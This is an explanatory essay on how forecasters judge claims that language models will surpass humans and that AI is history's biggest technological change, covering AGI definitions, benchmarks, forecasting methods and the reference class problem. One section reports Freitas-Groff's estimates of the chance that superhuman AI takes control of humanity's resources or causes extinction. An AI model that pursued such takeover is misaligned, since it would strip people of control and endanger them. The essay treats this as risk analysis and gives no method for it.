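# Will language models outpace humans across many domains, and would that make AI the biggest technological change? How forecasters judge the two claims

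## The two claims and the terms used to test them

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and how much difference that will make. Most of the current debate is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People often claim both that LLMs will do better than humans in most fields within a few years and that AI is the biggest technological change in history.

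Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, holds a version of the second claim. The Second Thoughts blog post *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* quotes him as thinking of AI as "more profound than electricity or fire". In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would be "enormous, exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution".

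Both statements are about the size of the change, but only the second has a date and depends on how capable the systems become, because it uses the word "superhuman". They also compare AI with different things. AI could be a bigger change than electricity but a smaller one than the Industrial Revolution. It could also be bigger than the Industrial Revolution without being the biggest change ever, if farming or the control of fire mattered more.

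Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recently made the claim about ability in unusually blunt terms. He expects AI systems to be at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field by about the end of 2027. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* describes this as his personal forecast, not Anthropic's position. He gave it to Palisade Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI and wants nobody to build superhuman intelligence yet, according to Infobae's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que casi todos los humanos van a quedar sin trabajo para siempre* (2026).

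One claim is about what models can do and the other is about what they change, and either could be true without the other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, splits the path from ability to impact into three stages. First a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people use it in ordinary products and work. Finally the effects on productivity, jobs or security grow large enough to measure. In American manufacturing, for example, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. So a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may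 both be right.

Earlier delays may not recur. Software spreads over the internet, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. But even Lin separates the two claims. Quoted in Indulgexpress' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?*, he expects "a large gap" between when AI could replace all human workers and when it does, partly because there are too few robots for physical work. The Second Thoughts post predicts even slower change. It calls massive change in the next few years unrealistic, but sees a strong case that within 50 years people will build AI whose impact rivals the rise of *Homo sapiens*.

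A language model could also have very large effects while remaining worse than specialists in most fields, if it is cheap and everybody uses it. Electricity remade the economy without outperforming anyone at law or mathematics. Sarma and colleagues note that systems well short of AGI might also pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion.

### Language models and benchmarks

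A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next piece (a word or a fragment of one). Developers train it on an enormous body of writing. At each point in the text, the training procedure calculates an error of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.7 if the model gave that piece a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to reduce the average error. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems in steps and use tools such as a web browser. The most capable models at any given date are called frontier models.

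Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, a language model is trained on text that covers law, medicine, programming and cookery, and it will attempt a question from any of them, well or badly. This is why someone might make a claim about "most fields" for a single system.

Researchers measure how well language models perform with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, released in 2020, has questions from 57 subjects. GPT-3 answered about 43% of them correctly that year, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. Later frontier models clustered in the high 80s. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when, as happened with MMLU, its scores hardly distinguish the best models.

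A test score is direct evidence only of how well a model answers those questions in that form. Any broader conclusion is an inference, so a high score on law questions does not establish that a model could run a case. The inference can be wrong because the test has leaked into the training text. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have been trained on the questions. The inference can also be wrong because developers tune their models for tests that get public attention.

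### How high is the bar?

In the claim that language models will outpace humans across many domains, "many" need not mean "most", and "humans" could mean average adults, working professionals or the best person alive. Forecasters who want to make checkable forecasts have to choose definitions, and they have chosen different ones.

The most detailed definition of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that passes a performance test and a cost test. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, defines AGI as "top-expert-dominating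 AI". Lin uses the phrase "broadly superhuman".

| Term | Human standard | Range of work | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (LEAP) | Better than the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On the market; running cost at most five times that of equivalent human labour |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None in the definition |
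| Broadly superhuman AI (Lin) | As good as or better than the best human expert | Almost every field; his examples are programming, film-making and politics | None reported |

These terms can't be ranked from easy to hard, because a system can meet a seemingly harder definition and fail a seemingly easier one. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that equals the best experts at virtually every cognitive task but costs fifty times a human wage to run. It is top-expert-dominating AI, but it is not AGI by LEAP's definition, which allows an AI to cost at most $5,000 for a job that costs $1,000 when a person does it. An equally capable system that its developer keeps to itself would also be top-expert-dominating AI but not AGI by that definition. By contrast, a cheap commercial model that beats nine in ten professionals on nine in ten tasks in every office occupation would meet LEAP's definition.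 It could still lose to the best people in every occupation, and then neither of the other two terms would apply.

Lin's examples raise another difficulty. There are tests for programming, but it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to be better than the best politician, because part of a politician's success lies in people's willingness to vote for a human.

So the dates alone don't show who is more optimistic. The median LEAP expert expects most panelists to agree by 2050 that AGI exists, assuming they agree before 2100 at all, while Lin's date is the end of 2027. The wording explains part of this gap, but most of it looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Lin sets a higher bar than LEAP, the best expert rather than the 90th percentile, yet his date is more than two decades earlier. LEAP's conditions on price and availability make its date later, but probably not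 by twenty years. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that definitions explain some of the dispute across the field, but that people in the same organisation with the same data often still come to very different conclusions.

In other cases the wording changes the forecast considerably. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", 69 years later. Definitions of the same term can also differ within one source. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as systems that do most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a far lower standard. The Forecasting Research Institute is similarly inconsistent. A footnote to its post describes the milestone as beating the *top* human performance on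 the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would raise the human standard to Lin's.

A forecast needs a probability as well as a threshold before anyone can score it. Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this prediction needs more work before it can be scored. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but the company has not always been so definite. Outsiders may also be slow to find out whether the prediction came true if a developer holds back its best systems.

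Some researchers object to any threshold because AI ability is jagged, with expert-level results in one area and elementary mistakes in another. A system that beats humans in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. One response is to publish a profile of abilities instead of a date. In 2025 work summarised by Sarma and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided human cognition into ten areas and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the level of a well-educated adult, with long-term memory among the worst deficits. The objection is weaker against a threshold such as "better than human experts at every task", which is coherent even if AI improves unevenly on the way to it.

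### The vocabulary of forecasting

Several terms in this debate come from general forecasting and are usually explained with the example of a building project. The numbers here are invented.

The inside view is a forecast from the details of the case, and the outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases. For example, a builder taking the inside view of a couple's house extension might allow two weeks for the foundations, four for the walls and roof, three for pipes and wiring, and three for finishing, for a total of 12 weeks. To take the outside view, the couple could look at how long their neighbours' extensions took. Of 20 such projects, three were finished within 12 weeks and half took longer than 20 weeks.

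The 20 extensions are the reference class. The base rate is the share of them with a given outcome, so the base rate of finishing within 12 weeks is 3 in 20, or 15%. A prior is the probability the couple give to finishing on time before they look at evidence about their own extension. If they know nothing yet about their builder, 15% is a sensible prior.

Then the couple learn that the builder already has the permits and all the materials. Suppose this was twice as common among the punctual projects as among the late ones. The prior odds of finishing on time were 3 to 17. The new evidence doubles the first number, so the odds become 6 to 17, a probability of 6/23, or about 26%. The details were useful, but the couple should still expect a delay. People who start from the builder's plan usually miss this, because a plan doesn't include problems like a burst pipe or an electrician who doesn't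 turn up.

For AI, the inside view uses evidence such as benchmark results, spending on chips and laboratories' methods. The outside view uses how often earlier technologies did what their enthusiasts promised, or how often anything has changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is fairly obvious which cases are similar to a house extension but not which are similar to AI, and the answer depends heavily on the choice.

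### Four ways to forecast AI

Trend extrapolation fits a curve to a quantity that has been measured for years and extends the curve. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Three more years of growth would multiply it by 64 at the lower rate and by 216 at the higher rate, so a modest disagreement about the growth rate becomes a large one about the result. The method rests on observed data, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that the measured quantity, such as computing power or test scores, has a stable relation to what forecasters want to predict.

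Historical comparison is a form of the outside view. Sarma and colleagues do not review it in detail, and they consider historical analogies of limited value because AGI has no precedent. Yet they turn to electrification when they discuss how fast AI will spread. Some comparison with the past seems hard to avoid, because the claim that AI would be "the biggest technological change in history" cannot be settled with data about AI alone.

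Expert elicitation means asking people for probabilities or dates in a structured way. Researchers know the technology, but they have no track record on AGI, and framing the question differently can move their answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets reward participants for accuracy, and their forecasts change faster in response to news. Their questions also need criteria that somebody can check, which usually makes the target narrower and easier to meet, and so the forecast date is probably earlier.

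Forecasters who build models state their assumptions explicitly and calculate what follows. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when the computing power available for AI would reach reference points based mostly on the human brain. Her median estimate was around 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and small changes to such inputs can shift the date Cotra's model produces by decades.

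Sarma and colleagues grade the resulting signals by how consistent and independent they are, not by how accurate they will prove. Trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier predicted dates are graded "high". Predictions of a specific year and forecasts of economic impact are graded "low", so both claims, as usually stated, are among the lowest-graded signals. Language models wrote most of the review's draft, which the human researchers then checked and revised. The review gathers existing work and adds no new data.

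It ends by listing five gaps. Small teams built the influential models, and hardly anyone else has systematically tried to reproduce or break them. Nobody can be calibrated on AGI because it has not happened, so Sarma and colleagues want tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Benchmarks stop being useful faster than researchers replace them. Forecasters lack good real-time indicators of a sudden acceleration, and only the laboratories have the most useful data, on how much AI contributes to AI research. The fifth gap, which matters most for the second claim, is the lack of a model with validated parameters that links what AI can do to how far society changes. Even the first step, from test results to real work, is difficult. A programmer's job involves large, changing codebases and colleagues with different habits, and a coding test includes little of either.

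## Why a forecast changes with the comparison class

Unlike the couple with the house extension, someone forecasting the impact of AI can compare it to very different things, such as electricity, every invention that people once expected to change the world, the arrival of humans among the other apes, or prophecies of a new age. Each comparison leads to a different estimate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and wrote about it long before computers existed.

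### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined a thirty-year-old man called John Smith, who lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three figures can be true at once, and Smith belongs to all three groups, so his chance of surviving the year seems to depend on which group we compare him with.

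Sometimes the classes are nested. Smith is an animal, a mammal, a man and an Englishman. Statistics about animals would be a poor guide to his health, because the average animal is so unlike him, but statistics about thirty-year-old men from his own village would rest on too few cases. Venn advised widening the class until widening it further would lose more in relevance than it gained in number of cases. Accident insurers of his day did roughly this when they sorted trades into ordinary, hazardous and extra-hazardous instead of setting a rate for each trade.

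Choosing a comparison class is harder when the classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). These figures don't show whether an English consumptive should go, because both could be correct whether nearly all English consumptives die there or nearly all recover. A doctor would probably guess that lungs matter more than birthplace, but that guess comes from medical knowledge, not the figures. Venn's solution was to count English consumptives separately.

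Similarly, AI is a heavily promoted new technology and may also be the arrival of a more capable kind of agent. Even with perfect records of how each kind of case turned out, we could not predict what happens when a case is both, and there are no earlier cases of both to count.

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If a hospital knows how thirty-year-old men with cancer fare in India, a forecaster should use its figure instead of those for broader groups. This is sensible for John Smith, because hospitals keep seeing more patients like him. For AI, the class of technologies that can do most human cognitive work contains no completed case. General-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and prompt further inventions, make a wider class but still a small one. The class of all inventions is large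 enough for statistics, but it includes things as unlike AI as the zip fastener. Reichenbach's rule also doesn't determine how to narrow a class. Two forecasters can both follow it when one narrows "new things that changed the world" to technologies and the other narrows it to species.

Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every main interpretation of probability meets some version of the reference class problem. Frequentists need a class because they define a probability as a frequency within one. On the classical theory, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, so it depends on how one divides up the cases. Someone who thinks of probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result has to specify the set-up. The logical theory, on which a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, has a similar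 difficulty.

Subjectivists, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, can avoid the problem by accepting any consistent set of beliefs. But then 1% and 99% are equally good answers about John Smith, and the theory gives no guidance. If they add that beliefs ought to follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Hájek proposes that we stop looking for *the* probability of an event and treat every probability as conditional on something, such as "given that he is a man of thirty". This removes the question of which figure is really Smith's, but Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which one to act on.

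Devanesan (2023) applies the argument to medicine in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor gains little by describing a patient's risk as a personal degree of belief, since she still has to decide which facts about the patient should constrain it. Likewise, a forecaster who says that 20% is just a personal estimate still has to decide which facts should constrain that estimate.

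### Where the method works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky brought reference classes into practical forecasting in the 1970s. They noticed that most people plan as the couple's builder did, from the details alone. The terms "inside view" and "outside view" came later. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the EA Forum, an effective altruism site, cites a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo for the terms.

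Experiments support the basic advice. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline. In another experiment, people who wrote detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who didn't expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas, so the detailed plans made the forecasts worse without making the shopping any faster.

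The method works because cases that look alike often share hidden causes. A forecaster doesn't need to know whether a student is lazy, busy or anxious, as long as the student's habits stay the same.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. According to the You On AI Encyclopedia's *Reference Class Forecasting*, the planner finds completed projects with a similar structure and uses the spread of their outcomes to correct the current estimate. The British government adopted the method as policy. In an invented example, a ministry plans a £1 billion railway and finds that one in five comparable lines went more than 60% over budget. If it will accept a one-in-five risk of running short, it should set aside £1.6 billion, even if its engineers are confident in their plan.

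Many railways have been completed, and people can agree on what each one cost. The new line resembles them about as much as they resemble one another, so the planner has little room to pick a set that favors the project. Delays also have much the same causes each time, such as bad ground and changing political demands.

AI's overall impact is hard to compare with past cases. The usual candidates, such as farming, writing and the steam engine, are few and differ from one another about as much as they differ from AI. There is also no definitive measure of how much each changed the world. The causes of change may differ too, because AI might do research that improves AI, and steam engines could not do research. Narrower questions about AI have better comparisons. Many benchmarks have a release date and a date by which models had saturated them, so they form a respectable reference class for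 forecasting how long the next benchmark will last.

### The dispute over using it for AI

The argument about AI started on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where many people took superhuman AI seriously early on. In "Reference class of the unclassreferenceable", which the LessWrong Wiki's *2010 Articles* lists under January 2010, a user called taw asked how they could justify this. People have always predicted the coming of a new world, good or evil, and taw put their success rate at 0%. Taw gave beliefs in almost omnipotent beings the same rate, and predictions based on technology that was nowhere near existing a slightly higher one. Taw therefore considered superhuman AI very unlikely, and invited readers to find a convincing reference class in which it was likely.

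Readers offered several comparison classes. One was shocking things that people said science would never do, such as building flying machines or turning one element into another. Another was beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which according to its proposer had also failed every time. A third reader pointed out that nobody had ever mass-produced a 16-nanometre processor, which manufacturers were doing about five years later. Others disputed the 0% success rate, since the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world and some of the people who built the factories knew it.

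These examples show that the world sometimes changes enormously, but they are weaker evidence for the arrival of superhuman AI than they were meant to be. A person can expect great changes in the next century and still doubt that superhuman AI will be one of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the founder of LessWrong, called arguing over comparison classes "reference class tennis". He put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, because both changed how new things come into existence. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with farming and industry, and taw compared it with the apocalypse of Daniel. Whatever happened, one of them could claim afterwards to have chosen the right class.

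Yudkowsky accepted the outside view, which predicts from similar past cases, for homework, because a student's next essay is much like the earlier ones. He objected to choosing one comparison class out of a hundred for a question about the world in twenty years and then declaring the discussion over. He preferred to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions. But people who forecast AI from its causes have no long record of success either. One reader also noted that you can win an argument over comparison classes by announcing that your subject belongs to the class of things best understood through their details.

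Venn had seen a version of this in insurance. If an office offered one rate to English people and another to consumptives, its English consumptive customers would describe themselves in whichever way was cheaper. The tables would then become inaccurate, because they relied on people joining each group in their natural proportions.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and long-term risk, argued in another LessWrong thread that some comparison classes should be rejected. His opponent thought that human experience had not changed meaningfully for thousands of years, so the historical record favoured business as usual. Shulman replied that wealth, life expectancy, energy use, population, travel, literacy and computing had all changed enormously since Rome. The opponent did not count any of these as meaningful changes, but agreed that a cheap, safe drug that kept people very happy would be one.

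Shulman compared this idea of meaningful change to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. The idea seemed similarly gerrymandered to him because it excluded huge past changes but included a fairly ordinary extension of modern medicine. His opponent replied that a concept of human experience that included the strength of materials looked gerrymandered to him instead, and the exchange ended there.

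Shulman and his opponent were partly disagreeing about what to forecast. Shulman has the better argument if the aim is to predict what technology will do. Economists and demographers collected his measures for other purposes, so nobody chose them to win this debate. But if "the biggest technological change in history" means the biggest change in how life feels, his opponent is right that data on energy use doesn't settle it.

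Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led work on the *AI 2027* scenario, thought the term "outside view" was doing harm. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he listed methods he had heard people call the outside view. They included using real reference classes with data, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's model of when AI might arrive appeared on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. His main complaint was that people used the good evidence for reference-class forecasting to lend authority to methods without such evidence, including intuition.

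Kokotajlo recommended that people drop both terms and name the method they are using. Some readers thought a permanent ban went too far, since most of the methods on the list involve learning from other cases. The EA Forum page keeps the older meaning and gives "reference class forecasting" as another name for the outside view. Kokotajlo also separated reference classes from analogies, which rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Pichai's comparison of AI with electricity and fire is an analogy.

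### A table of reference classes for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff estimated how likely superhuman AGI is to cause human extinction and what share of humanity's resources it would come to control. The choice of comparison class affects these estimates just as it affects forecasts of whether AI will be the biggest technological change. His estimates for extinction within 50 years are as follows.

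| Reference class | What he measured | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest and highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Chance that asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and similar threats end humanity | 0.0054% | 0.00037% | 0 to 0.056% |
| More capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0.52% | 0 to 67% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0.072% | 0.14% | 0 to 0.10% |
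| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.065% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes extinction, given that none has so far | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.61% to 6.3% |

By the arithmetic means, a forecaster who compares AI with new species gets a risk about 1,200 times higher than one who compares it with asteroids and other known threats. The comparison with species makes sense because people already argue about AI by pointing to what humans did to other animals, and most arguments for the risk are about intelligence in general. A list of things that people have plausibly said could end humanity is also an obvious place to look for a base rate. Freitas-Groff notes that AI might be worse than the threats on that list because, unlike an asteroid, it can pursue goals, but also that the danger from AI is more speculative.

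The estimate also depends on choices made within each class. About half of all species of large animals died out in the millennia after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, the estimate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven caused no extinctions, so counting all eight lowers the estimate to 6.25%. If all 450 or so primate species count as intelligent newcomers, it falls to 0.11%. He also assumed that an AI would act faster than humans do and used estimates of computing power to convert "50 years" to its pace, so even this comparison with the past depends on a model of how AI works.

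The chance that an invention causes human extinction is hard to estimate because extinction has never happened, and nobody would be around to record it. Freitas-Groff starts from the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard assumption for someone with very little information, and updates it on the historical record. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%, while grouping the same history into seven broad categories gives 6%, about ten times as high. These figures are close to the two ends of his range.

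The fact that no invention has ended humanity is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each threatening invention had a 5.5% chance of ending humanity, we would still have about a 1% chance of surviving 81 of them. If we count only seven categories of invention, the risk from each could be nearly 50% and we would have the same 1% chance of surviving them all.

Freitas-Groff then averages across the classes, giving the most weight to new species and the next most to known extinction threats. The arithmetic average is 3.75%, more than a hundred times the geometric average of 0.032%.

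A simplified version shows why, using only new species at 6.7% and known threats at 0.0054%, with equal weight. Their arithmetic mean is 3.3%. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts the probabilities to odds, multiplies them and takes a root, giving about 0.2%. If the figure for known threats were a thousand times smaller, the arithmetic mean would still be 3.3%, but the geometric mean would drop to about 0.006%. The largest estimate dominates an arithmetic mean, while an estimate near zero can pull a geometric mean down almost without limit. An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest value.

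Which average makes sense depends on what the estimates represent. If a forecaster thinks that one of two classes is the right comparison and gives each a 50% chance, probability theory requires the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is more natural for combining several people's estimates of the same quantity, and Freitas-Groff cites an argument by Jaime Sevilla for pooling forecasts this way. The estimates in the table come from different reference classes, not different people, so the arithmetic mean of 3.75% is probably the better summary. But that figure depends almost entirely on how much weight the more alarming classes get.

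The figures for control over resources need more caution. Freitas-Groff reports that after 50 years superhuman AI would control 16% of resources by the arithmetic mean and 26% by the geometric mean. The 26% is probably a mistake. His geometric mean is 0.8% after ten years and 3.3% in the long run, and no class has a higher figure at 50 years than in the long run, so unless he changed the weights, the mean at 50 years cannot be above 3.3%. He also makes smaller errors. For example, the geometric mean for current AI systems in the table above is higher than the highest estimate. He describes the work as rough and asks readers not to treat it as the final word. These problems don't change his broad finding that the expected share of resources under AI control is far larger than the chance of extinction.

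Freitas-Groff thinks the complaint about tennis is informative but does not rule out using comparison classes, because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread gives a reasonable range, and readers can see which comparison a high or low number depends on. Most of his classes do not support a chance of extinction above 50%, so someone who believes the chance is that high needs an argument beyond those classes.

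### Can anything settle the choice?

Shulman suggested combining many ways of dividing up history and giving less weight to complicated, ad hoc ones. Freitas-Groff, in a similar approach, starts with equal weights, reduces them where two estimates largely repeat each other, and departs from this when one class seems much more relevant. This makes it harder to win an argument by inventing a convenient class, but the result can still change a lot with the weights. In the simplified example, raising the weight on new species from 25% to 75% moves the arithmetic mean from 1.7% to 5%, and the geometric mean from 0.03% to 1.2%. Penalizing complexity doesn't help choose between those weights, because "new species" and "extinction threat" are equally simple ideas.

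Forecasters can sometimes use statistics to find the features that matter. In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed that courts choose between reference classes as statisticians choose between models, for example with Akaike's information criterion. The criterion is 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates and *L* is the probability of the observed outcomes under the fitted model. A lower value is better, so a feature that adds one quantity is worth including only if it makes the observed outcomes more than about 2.7 times as probable. An insurer with a million policies can use a test like this to decide whether occupation or birthplace matters.

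The test has little power with only a handful of historical technologies. If some of ten past inventions transformed society, a yes-or-no feature assigned to each invention by coin toss has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking out exactly those. People who compare AI with history can easily think of a thousand features, so they can expect to find about one that does this by luck.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) is more hopeful about cases where people make many predictions at once, because statistical tools can limit the errors that a poor choice of class causes across all of them. These tools can't solve the problem for an individual case, such as the total impact of AI. That would take an ideal class, in which the probability stays the same however the members are divided, and nobody can find or verify such a class with finite data.

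The LessWrong discussion *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* includes suggestions to test rival rules of thumb on data and to intersect the proposed classes to get a smaller, more relevant one. Venn intersected classes in this way with his example of English consumptives. The method works when the resulting class has members to count, but for AI it soon leaves none.

The most useful remedy is to treat the base rate as a starting point, as Freitas-Groff recommends, along with Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner in *Superforecasting*. Freitas-Groff also estimates the chance that a major invention transforms society, which bears directly on whether AI will be a great change. His estimates run from 1.25% to 17.8%, depending on how he defines the class, and he uses his own judgement to decide which inventions count.

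Suppose two forecasters start from the ends of that range and then see evidence that is ten times more likely if AI will be transformative than if it won't. The one who started at 1.25% moves to 11%, and the one who started at 17.8% moves to 68%. If the evidence is a hundred times more likely, they move to 56% and 96%, so both think transformation is more likely than not. Strong evidence can therefore make the choice of class much less important. But to judge how strong the evidence is, the forecasters need the details that the outside view leaves out. They must also avoid counting the same fact twice. If they compare AI with electricity because AI has a wide range of uses, they can't also treat that range as extra evidence that AI will turn out like electricity.

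## How often history brings changes of this size

To estimate how often enormous technological change happens, we can count past changes and divide by some measure of how much history has passed. Such a change looks almost impossible within one lifetime if we divide by years, but fairly likely if we divide by the number of people who have lived or by how far the economy has grown. Much of a 2024 argument between two bloggers was about which measure to use.

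### The case against living at a special time

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer responds to the author Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform humanity soon. In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. DeBoer wants commentators, especially those who write about AI, to assume that they do not live at a privileged time either.

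Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years. DeBoer allows another 50,000, for a total of 300,000, and gives Harari a life of 100 years. That life covers about 0.033% of human existence, and deBoer asks why the most important period should overlap with it. (He gives the figure as 0.33%, a slip that makes his own case look ten times weaker.)

His other two arguments are better. One is that people overrate their own era because they experience everything from inside it and want to matter. If people in every century would think their own century decisive, our belief that ours is decisive is no evidence that we are right.

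The other argument is that progress has slowed. Charts of economic history usually show a line that is flat for 10,000 years and then nearly vertical, which hides a slowdown since about 1970. DeBoer thinks that electricity, sanitation, germ theory, motor vehicles and flight, all products of roughly 1830 to 1970, did far more for people than the iPhone. So someone can accept that the industrial era is extraordinary and still doubt that the 2020s are. DeBoer doesn't rule out that we live in a special time, but he thinks the claim needs extraordinary evidence.

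The calculation based on years gives every century the same chance of containing the great event. One of deBoer's readers compared this to quoting airliners' low accident rate to passengers who have just watched a wing come off.

### Years, people or progress

Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the same objection at more length in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He began with two events from deBoer's lifetime: the false missile alarm of 1983, which was probably the closest humanity has come to destroying itself, and what he considers the biggest climate shock. It would be a remarkable coincidence for both to fall within one lifetime if such events were spread evenly over 300,000 years. Alexander picked both examples with hindsight, and he admits that a larger warming happened 130,000 years ago, although it took thousands of years. But few people would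 expect nuclear weapons to have been as likely more than 180,000 years ago as in the twentieth century.

Alexander then argued that different kinds of events are spread evenly over different things. Asteroid strikes are spread over years, so the chance that the biggest one of the past 300,000 years falls within a given century really is about 0.03%. Great playwrights are spread over people. About 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now, a figure deBoer also gives, so the chance that the greatest playwright in history is alive today is about 7%.

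Inventions depend on how much technical and economic progress is going on. Alexander estimated that the world economy had grown from $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion during deBoer's life, so two-thirds of all absolute growth happened in that time. But absolute growth is a poor measure of importance. Farming that raises a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 is a bigger change than a new tractor that raises it from 10,000 to 10,100, even though the tractor adds more bushels.

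Alexander therefore used a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. On that scale, about 20% of economic growth happened in deBoer's lifetime. To allow for the slowdown, he also looked at total factor productivity, which measures output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. He estimated by eye from a paper on the subject that 15% of productivity growth, also on a logarithmic scale, happened in deBoer's lifetime.

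So he gave a 15% chance that the greatest single advance in history so far falls within deBoer's life. He doubled this to 30% for a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, because there have been two of them. As a check, he noted that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago. He said that framing the question differently could change such results by a factor of two or three.

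### Testing the 30%

The share of progress within one lifetime depends on when the count begins. A tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so if it makes up Alexander's 20% of the total, the total is about 8 doublings, or roughly 240-fold growth. The world economy would then have started at about $0.5 trillion, close to the $430 billion that the website HumanProgress gives for 1500. According to the data vendor Knoema, Angus Maddison's estimates show the economy growing 348-fold between AD 1 and 2008, or 8.4 doublings, which would make the share at most 19%. Alexander's 20% therefore fits a start within the last two thousand years, long after people invented farming.

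Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) provides a longer series. It reconstructs world output back to two million BC and estimates how many times output doubled in each era. In Hanson's main industrial period, output doubled every 15 years, so a person who turned 40 in 2000 had lived through about 2.7 doublings. The shares in the table follow from his figures.

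| Start of the count | Doublings of world output up to 2000 | Share within the last 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two million BC | 25.7 | 10% |
| About 4700 BC, when farming became dominant | 17.0 | 16% |
| 1730 | 9.5 | 28% |

The same person's lifetime contains 10% of all progress if the count includes hunter-gatherers and 28% if it doesn't. Choosing a start date means choosing a reference class, much like choosing between Englishmen and consumptives in Venn's example. Hanson's series also shows faster recent growth than Alexander's tripling. With Alexander's growth, the share since two million BC would be only about 6%.

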